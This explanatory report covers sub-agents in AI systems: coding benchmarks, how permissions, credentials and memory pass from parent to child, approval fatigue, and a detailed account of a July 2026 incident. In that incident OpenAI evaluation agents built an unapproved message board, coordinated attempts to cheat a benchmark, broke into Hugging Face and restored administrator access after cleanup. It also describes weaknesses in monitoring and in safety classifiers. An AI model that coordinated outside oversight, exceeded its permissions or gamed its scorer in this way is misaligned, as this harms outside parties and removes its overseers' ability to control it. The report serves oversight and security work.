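One possible explanation is that an agent works less well as its conversation gets longer. To test this, Lyu and colleagues took the code a single agent had written after 8 to 12 hours and had an agent continue it, either keeping the old conversation or starting an empty one every three hours. The fresh agent made faster progress during the first hour in all six comparisons, but it finished clearly ahead in only one, with GPT-6.1 Sol on delta. There, the agent with the old conversation spent an hour on syntax highlighting, the one unfinished item in its notes, and six hours later it was still passing the same tests. The fresh agents reread the manual and found other faults. After spending $153 each, two series of fresh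 conversations had reached 91.7% and 89.3%, about the same as the 90.1% achieved with sub-agents, while the agent that kept its conversation had reached 82.5%.

Fresh conversations did not close the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol on delta, where the structure of the code may matter more. The single agent wrote all 7,728 lines in one file, while the agents working together produced 22 files. Short, separate files are easier to change without breaking something else, but comparing finished programs doesn't show whether dividing the code caused the better score. In shorter runs on delta, the researchers gave a single agent the same instruction to split the program into modules and test each one. The instruction accounted for at most 3.5 points of the sub-agents' 13.8-point lead.

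Dividing the work can also leave gaps between the parts. When GPT-5.6 Sol recreated the Lua programming language, the parent wrote the core and gave each of nine standard libraries to a different sub-agent. Two of the libraries needed information about which functions were currently running, and no agent had the job of providing it. This gap accounted for 69 of the 76 tests that only the single agent passed.

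A late change by the parent can do similar damage. On solar, the parent added a check that rejected any text followed by a line break, which every import line contains. It then ran 27 tests, but all of them used one-line programs, so it missed the mistake. Single agents made this kind of error too, but the runs with sub-agents failed more tests because of it. Two of the 30 long runs with sub-agents ended with a program that would not build, and none of the 38 single-agent runs did.

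### Why a research system benefited more

In 2025 Anthropic described a multi-agent research system that performed better largely because it used more tokens. Lyu and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in the system's performance. Ali and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimates that a single agent used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system about fifteen times as many. Models have changed a great deal since then, so these figures are mainly of historical interest, but they help explain why the programming results look less favourable.

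Part of the difference comes from the kind of task. Two agents can search different sources without affecting each other, and the parent can combine what they find. When agents write parts of the same program, each depends on decisions the others are making, because the parts have to work together. Anthropic noted that most programming tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel than search tasks do.

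Anthropic's estimates imply that its multi-agent system used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent (15 / 4 = 3.75), close to the cost multiple of 3.8 that Lyu and colleagues found on the randomly drawn NL2Repo tasks. If tokens explain most of the performance, a comparison that gives one side four times as many cannot show that the gain came from dividing the work. But a single agent cannot always make good use of a larger budget. On delta, GPT-5.6 Sol working alone gained only half a point between its twelfth and twentieth hours. Sub-agents may be worth paying for when a single agent has stopped improving and the result is valuable enough.

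Single agents have also improved. GPT-6.1 Sol working alone scored 88.2% on atlas for $4.70, while GPT-5.6 Sol with sub-agents scored 76.8% for $31. The newer model worked longer before stopping and did more of its own checking. Over the sixteen hard tasks, the average gain from sub-agents fell from 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 6.0 with GPT-6 Sol and 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol.

Lyu and colleagues conclude from this that newer models need sub-agents less, but their results are mixed. On the ten hard tasks they drew at random, the median gain rose across the same three models, from 2.0 to 5.6 to 8.4 points. The average fell mainly because the newest model no longer needed help on a few tasks, such as atlas, and because one sub-agent's faulty code lowered its score on another task by 28 points. Samway and colleagues, whose separate study they cite, built their own team of agents and found the largest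 gains on easy tasks, not hard ones. For now, a developer who changes models or harnesses would need to measure the benefit again, ideally against a single agent with clear instructions for checking its work.

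## What a sub-agent inherits: permissions, credentials and memory

A sub-agent gets the same authority as the agent that creates it, unless the parent or the harness gives it less. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a printer's October invoice. The agent can read mail, send mail and pay invoices, and it creates a sub-agent to find the invoice. Without a restriction, both agents can now spend the user's money.

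A sub-agent can inherit permissions, credentials and memory from its parent. Permissions are what the harness lets it do. Credentials are secrets, such as passwords or access tokens, that outside services accept as proof of who is calling. Memory is text from the parent's conversation and files, which may include private information and instructions. Often the harness sets all three by default, and the parent's model chooses none of them. In OpenAI's Agents API, for example, sub-agents inherit outside tools and the credentials for them. When the parent's model does choose, it tends to grant too much, as in the ClawArena-Team experiments.

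### A model of what a parent hands over

*When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) describes a system of agents as a tree, in which every agent except the main one has exactly one parent. Creating a child adds a branch and fixes several settings. The last column gives a sensible choice for each in the invoice search.

| Setting | What it controls | For the invoice search |
|---|---|---|
| Capability set, κ | Whether the child may create, stop, instruct or message agents, read memory, or talk to the user | Message the parent |
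| Role, ρ | Which tools and services the child may use, written τ(ρ) | Read mail |
| Memory mode, μ | Whether the child gets all, part or none of the parent's memory | Part: the printer's name and the month |
| Lifespan, λ | Whether the child exists for one task or keeps running | One task |

A safe harness must then enforce three rules. A child's memory must stay within its memory mode, so a child that should get part of the parent's memory gets only the part the parent selected. Its access must stay within its role:

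Access(child) ⊆ τ(ρ(child)).

An agent may stop only its own children, except that the main agent may stop any agent. As written, this rule does not let an agent in the middle of the tree stop its grandchildren, so a cascading cancellation would have to come from the harness or pass down one level at a time.

### Attenuation as a subset rule

The rule about roles does not compare the child with its parent. A badly defined role could therefore give a child a power that its parent lacks. As part of their proposed defences, Cai and colleagues add that a parent may not grant anything it does not hold. This is attenuation. If A(x) is everything agent x may do, then

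A(child) ⊆ A(parent).

In the example, A(parent) = {read mail, send mail, pay invoices}. The rule allows the child to have any subset of these permissions, so the parent cannot grant a power to delete mail, but it could still pass on everything it has. The older principle of least privilege prevents this by limiting the child to what its task needs, here {read mail}. If this child creates a child of its own, the grandchild can read mail at most.

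Even "read mail" covers the whole mailbox. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies least privilege at five levels, which could limit the invoice search as follows:

| Level | Limit on the child |
|---|---|
| Tools it can see | Mail search only |
| When it may use them | Until it has found the invoice |
| Arguments it may supply | Messages from the printer, sent in October or later |
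| Data it gets back | The invoice, without unrelated correspondence |
| What it may delegate | Nothing |

A strict rule that a child's permissions must be a subset of its parent's is awkward for specialists. In ClawArena-Team, the parent has to create children that open files the parent cannot, which the rule would forbid. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, suggests "meta-permissions", which govern what an agent may grant to others. A parent could then have a child read a confidential file that the parent cannot open. However, the parent would still receive the child's report, so anyone setting the parent's meta-permissions should treat them as a form of access.

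Dividing work among agents does not necessarily divide authority. If a parent that can pay invoices alone gives all its permissions to each of three children, any of the four agents can pay an invoice alone. If one agent has to prepare a payment and a different one has to approve it, both must fail for a wrong payment to go through. *AuthorityLens* (2026) distinguishes replicating authority from separating it, and warns that creating sub-agents can replicate it.

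### What children inherited in practice

Cai and colleagues tested version 3.13 of OpenClaw and compared it with Hermes and another open-source framework, Agent Zero. In OpenClaw, children could receive far more of the parent's memory than their task required, including rules meant only for the parent. A harmful instruction in one agent's memory could therefore affect agents created later for unrelated work. Children could also use tools unrelated to their role and stop their siblings.

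The same weaknesses appeared with models from five other vendors, which suggests that the harness was the main cause. Hermes and Agent Zero gave children less memory and did not have the problem with siblings, but neither framework ensured that a child's tools matched its role. The tests did not measure how often ordinary use exposes these weaknesses.

A copy also doesn't include later changes to the parent's memory. If someone removes a harmful instruction from the parent's memory, a child that already copied it still has it.

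Cai and colleagues propose three defences:

- A registry records each child's permissions when the parent creates it. The harness checks every tool call against that record and blocks anything outside it.
- Labels on each part of the parent's memory determine which parts a child with a given role may receive.
- A shared log records later changes. Before using an item it copied at time t₀, the child checks whether the log contains a withdrawal of that item after t₀.

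They report no measured effect for any of these, but argue for each weakness how a defence would have blocked it. They also prove that the registry keeps a child within its recorded permissions, though this follows almost directly from checking every call. The proof does not show whether the recorded permissions suit the task or how many legitimate actions the registry would block. *Authorization Architectures* recommends measuring these false denials and the burden on users, alongside the attacks a defence prevents.

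Labelling may be the hardest part, because one paragraph of conversation can contain both a detail the sub-agent needs and a secret it should not have. Cai and colleagues leave labelling accuracy to future work.

The registry also never changes a child's permissions after creation. No one can get the harness to widen them, but the harness cannot narrow them either. If the user withdraws access to the mailbox, the harness would have to stop the child.

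### Checking authority again before each privileged action

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, in a framework written for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, treat permission as something to check throughout a task. Their framework covers agents run by one organisation, agents run by several organisations under shared rules, and agents on the open internet with no central authority. Sub-agents within one company's harness belong to the first group, where the company can apply every control itself.

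Two of its controls concern delegation. One narrows authority at each step, so that a child gets permissions for its task instead of its parent's full set. The other rechecks authorisation at every privileged action, especially after a handoff, a delay or a retry.

The second control is necessary because a child with few permissions can still influence a parent that has many. In security this is called the confused deputy problem: an agent without a permission gets an agent that has it to act on its behalf. The invoice child cannot pay anyone, but if it returns the wrong invoice, the parent may pay it. Before the payment goes through, the harness should therefore check:

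1. whether the parent still has permission to make payments
2. whether the user authorised a payment to this company, for this purpose and amount
3. whether the user has changed or withdrawn the request since.

The child's report cannot settle any of these points, just as a message between agents in Claude Code cannot convey the user's consent. The second check also depends on how specific the user's instruction was. A harness can compare a payment with "pay the printer's October invoice", but almost any payment would fit "take care of my bills".

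Reid and colleagues did not test these controls. They based the framework on existing research and on conversations with companies, few of which were deliberately connecting agents yet. Their case for renewed checks is sound in principle, but they do not show how much overhead the checks would add.

### Credentials that can only get narrower

A harness can refuse a tool call, but an outside service checks only the credential. If the invoice child holds the user's mail password, the mail service will also let it send messages, even if its role doesn't include sending. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend giving each agent its own identity, linked to a named owner, rather than letting it use shared credentials or those of the person it acts for.

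Tomašev and colleagues suggest a token that wraps a credential in restrictions, such as read-only access to one folder. Each agent can add restrictions before passing the token on, which applies the subset rule to the credential itself. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote in February 2026, the Model Context Protocol had no built-in way to limit a tool to read-only access.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a similar credential, which a human owner issues to one agent for a fixed period and can revoke early. An expiry time would limit the harm from a child that keeps running after its parent has stopped, even if nobody notices. But if the period is too short, a slow child may lose access before it finishes.

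### Who remains responsible

Authority should shrink along a chain of delegation, but Tomašev and colleagues argue that responsibility should not. In the earlier example of a hotel booking, suppose the hotel's agent passes the payment to another company's agent, which charges the wrong amount. The travel company holds the hotel responsible under their agreement, and the hotel seeks compensation from the payment company. The hotel also has to check the payment agent's work and send the travel company a signed record of the check.

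In a long chain, a user cannot reasonably audit every agent. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the user for renewed authority. An agent cannot pay damages, so in practice the company that operates it would have to accept the liability. Reid and colleagues argue that every agent needs an identifiable party who is accountable for it, because dismissal and liability do not deter agents as they deter employees.

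When one company runs all the agents, there is no chain of contracts to follow. If the invoice child finds the wrong invoice and the parent pays it, the company is responsible for both errors. It can still use its records to find what to fix, although some failures result from several reasonable actions rather than one decisive mistake. Reid and colleagues suggest assigning accountability to particular roles in advance instead of relying on an investigation to find who was at fault.

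Tomašev and colleagues also warn against making a person a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they could not really control. A user who clicks "approve" hundreds of times a day could easily become one.

### The costs of narrow grants

A task fails if a narrow grant leaves out something the child needs. For example, the printer may have emailed a link to a shared folder instead of attaching the invoice. A child that can read only mail cannot open the folder, so it must give up or ask for more access. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) explains that an agent's needs can change as it discovers new parts of a task, so a fixed set of permissions is often too broad or causes interruptions.

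*SkillScope* (2026) measured the effect of narrowing permissions for skills, which are packages of instructions and files that teach an agent a procedure. After narrowing, the number of skills that triggered actions with excessive privileges fell from 95 to 13. Simply removing the privileged steps instead substantially harmed legitimate tasks. These results may not carry over to sub-agents.

Models are unreliable at choosing permissions. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites a test, AuthBench, in which coding agents often left out permissions they needed and included ones they did not. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* cites another test, in which 6 of 11 models chose a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30% of cases. A parent that decides what its child receives may both withhold permissions the child needs and grant ones it does not.

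### Tired users approve too much

People pay less attention to permission prompts as they accumulate, so asking the user whenever a sub-agent needs more access is less safe than it seems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most prompts probably concern routine commands.

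A test by Anthropic gives stronger evidence. According to the website Hyrax, testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and Hyrax's figures do not show how often the classifier blocked safe commands.

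User review fails partly because of the approval prompts themselves. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that inadequate user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, often because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

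Sub-agents probably make this worse, because several children can send requests at the same time and the user may not know why the parent created a particular child.

### Asking less often and more clearly

One proposal is to ask a person for approval only before actions that could do serious harm. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving agents standing permissions for routine, reversible work and temporary permissions for high-stakes work, with a person's approval where appropriate. Reid and colleagues recommend letting automated rules handle low-risk actions and sending irreversible or unusual ones to a person. They also suggest limiting how many decisions each reviewer handles and inserting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them.

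Many tools let users approve a class of actions in advance, often for the rest of a session. This reduces the number of prompts, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that "always allow" choices can silently widen what an agent may do. Some participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that did more than they had asked while staying within the workspace they had allowed. Approving a class of actions such as "edit files in this folder" is therefore safer if the approval also ends with the task.

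A sandbox, which isolates an agent's tools from the rest of the computer, can make many permission prompts unnecessary, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that the sandbox must be configured for each new capability. Users can also approve a plan instead of each step. According to Hyrax, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than individual prompts. But approving a plan does not guarantee that the agent will follow it.

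*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on renewed approval. It tested systems that tie each approval to the specific effect of an action. These systems completed all 97 harmless tasks with an average of 0.75 prompts per task. At that rate, a user would see 50 prompts after about 67 tasks, the point at which Anthropic's testers were catching very little. However, the study used simulated approvers, so it shows that renewed approval can require few prompts, but not that real users would read them. Its model of fatigue suggests that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones cover the actions that matter.

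Automated review further reduces the number of permission prompts, and Anthropic has made it the default on several Claude Code plans. In Anthropic's test, the classifier still let through 116 dangerous commands. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites another test, using deliberately ambiguous prompts, in which automated systems missed some attempts to exceed permissions. Users may also have little control over how the reviewer decides. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found this problem in commercial agents.

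For the invoice, the harness could combine these methods. It would let the child search the printer's messages without asking the user and end that access when the child reports back. The user would then see one request from the harness, showing the company, amount, bank account and original invoice.

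## The July 2026 Hugging Face incident: agents messaging outside any approved channel

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills and intended each one to work alone. Instead, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up inside a shared OpenAI service. OpenAI discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents had been involved.

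OpenAI's evaluation system launched all of these agents, each with its own task, so they had no parent agent and were not sub-agents. They still found one another, handed out work and asked each other to stop, without any of the operations that a harness provides.

Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, where they had the board's contents and about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but they state that, except where noted, it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. There was too much material to read, so they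 left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They warn that its summaries may contain errors or be too charitable to the agents.

### From the first note to containment

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a secret string. It has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Some of those 198 are probably impossible. According to OpenAI, they made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

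| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note in a shared service, asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using the board |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the board, but on-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Heavy use by agents brings the service down; OpenAI rebuilds it, which wipes the board |
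| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents start a new board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, informs Hugging Face and blocks ExploitGym |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |
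| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the main model involved and others related to it |

OpenAI staff had therefore noticed the board twice before the attack. The leaders handling the outage in July did not know about it, or did not understand its significance. They closed the security holes they had found and restarted the evaluations. Agents had a new board within about two days of the rebuild. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded faster to some early signals.

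The attack had greatly weakened before anyone knew whose agents were behind it. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents on the board, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same time. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended them but could not identify it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

### Why attribution took so long

Hugging Face did not know who was running the attackers. It reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and still could not tell which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It also reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

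The alert two days later was about agents' activity inside OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI did not yet link it to Hugging Face. On 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account with an outside company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack, and its investigators had come across the same account. The two companies could connect the agents' activity to the attack only by comparing their evidence.

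OpenAI had launched the agents, so it could have known that a large ExploitGym evaluation was running. But a list of runs would not have shown that agents in separate runs were working together, or that some were inside another company's systems. Similarly, OpenAI's `list_agents` action does not show what an agent has done outside the tree.

Identifying individual agents was harder still. Many runs used the same credential for the shared service, so a credential in a log was not enough to identify the agent. The agents also chose their own names on the board. After the attack, OpenAI had trouble finding every running copy of the models. By 23 July staff had reported that all work involving the main model's family was shut down, but on 29 July OpenAI found and stopped another version.

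### How participation spread

The first message on the new board asked for help with an impossible task. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Agents that found the board often expressed excitement in their chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to find it.

In the board's first hours, agents mostly worked together on valid solutions to their tasks, but by 10 July most messages concerned ways to cheat on ExploitGym. Early on 11 July, an agent found a way to get private data from Hugging Face, and another confirmed that the method worked and posted it. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to more than 90%. These agents were not typical of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched for the evaluations, because most never used the board and those that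 did were often already looking for a way to cheat.

Few agents seem to have joined because another agent told them to. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as wanting access to the program that would score their work, or information about it, and 25 as citing an assignment or a division of labour. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully.

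The agents wanted this information because of a shared mistake. Many already had the secret string for their task, but after reading the published paper about ExploitGym, they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version did not check this. The agents spread the false assumption through the board along with useful findings, and the attack did not improve their scores.

### Orders that nobody enforced

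One agent with a large budget sent hundreds of assignments, and some recipients passed on parts of their work. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work traceable to that agent. Agents also created mailboxes for themselves and used words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to coordinate.

These words worked only when other agents chose to follow them. One agent wanted to replace a teammate's missing file, so it announced a countdown and acted only after nobody objected. Another agent allowed about 40 seconds for a veto on a riskier plan, then went ahead. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent complained that others were ignoring its requests to pause.

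Messages could also override an agent's caution. One agent had stopped before running code on Hugging Face's systems because its task did not authorise it. Another agent then posted GO with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead. In Claude Code, by contrast, a message from another agent never counts as the user's consent. Agents also pressed others to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, and some agreed.

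Peer pressure sometimes also restrained agents. One agent asked on the board whether to email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea.

The agents also had trouble telling who had written a message. After one accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 agents had published keys and the board held 429 signed messages. A signature could show that two messages came from the same sender, but it did not give the sender authority over anyone.

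Some agents refused to take part, but objections rarely changed what agents did. A search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them tried. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others reasoned that they had no way to do it. A clear way to report problems might help, though neither investigation tested this.

### Was the official messaging tool to blame?

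The incident can be read as showing that official tools for messaging between agents are the danger. OpenAI trains its models to work together through such a tool, and it had trained the research model behind most of the attack partly for collaboration. OpenAI believes this training led the agents to habitually seek each other out. In one training run that contributed to the model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data, became more common.

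This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI found the pattern by searching old transcripts and reports no comparison with a model trained without the tool. If the explanation is right, removing the tool after training would not remove what the model had learned.

The facts better support a second reading, that omitting the official tool does not guarantee isolation. OpenAI left it out of these evaluations, and about 1,200 agents communicated anyway. Omitting it may still make communication less likely, but agents are isolated only if none can write anything another can read.

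An approved channel also lets a harness record messages, limit them or, as in Claude Code, review them before delivery. Developers lose part of this advantage when the messages are encrypted, as they are in OpenAI's Responses API. Investigators could read much of the improvised board afterwards, but OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors had not been running on these evaluations.

### What it shows about ordinary products

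The incident cannot be used to estimate how often a parent with a few sub-agents would behave this way, because the agents had unusually large budgets and tasks that were often impossible, and OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure their full abilities. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release.

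The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, but with safeguards that were missing here. In later tests, the tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's harness and instructions. That is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the tests itself and did not measure unapproved messaging.

Ordinary products can still have unofficial channels. In OpenAI's Agents API, for example, one child can leave a note for another in a file on the shared filesystem. That may be harmless or even useful, but a log of official messages may not contain everything the agents told each other.

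### Changes to monitoring and stopping

OpenAI now requires automated chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. For its more powerful Astra-class models, the requirement covers all tool use. OpenAI is also defining which behaviours staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents or between separate runs.

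The system pages staff at any hour for the most severe alerts, and they are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default of 27 June, when responders found the board and let the evaluation continue. OpenAI is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page.

The monitors are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so a pause could take an hour. On 11 July, participation in the attack began to climb about 80 minutes after an agent first got private data from Hugging Face. An alert when the agent got that data would have left little time, but the board had already existed for more than two days. OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI improved those monitors using what it learned from this incident,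 so they may do less well on a different one.

Another tool, still in development in August, would let responders stop all evaluations or all agents of a given type at once. This works better for a group than stopping agents one by one, which lets the remaining agents continue the work. But stopping a group does not remove what it has left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material from earlier agents in the shared service and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI cleaned up the next day, disabling 311 storage areas used for messages and removing 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

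A later case raises doubts about how quickly OpenAI can stop even one agent. California sued the company on 16 November, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the state's allegations, which no court has tested. According to the state, an agent escaped its isolation during a training run on 20 September and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before people intervened.

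The complaint also states that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, while it had made 27 cases public. Not all of these were successful attacks. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state also alleges OpenAI refused to give details of the full set. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell how many of the other cases involved agents working together.
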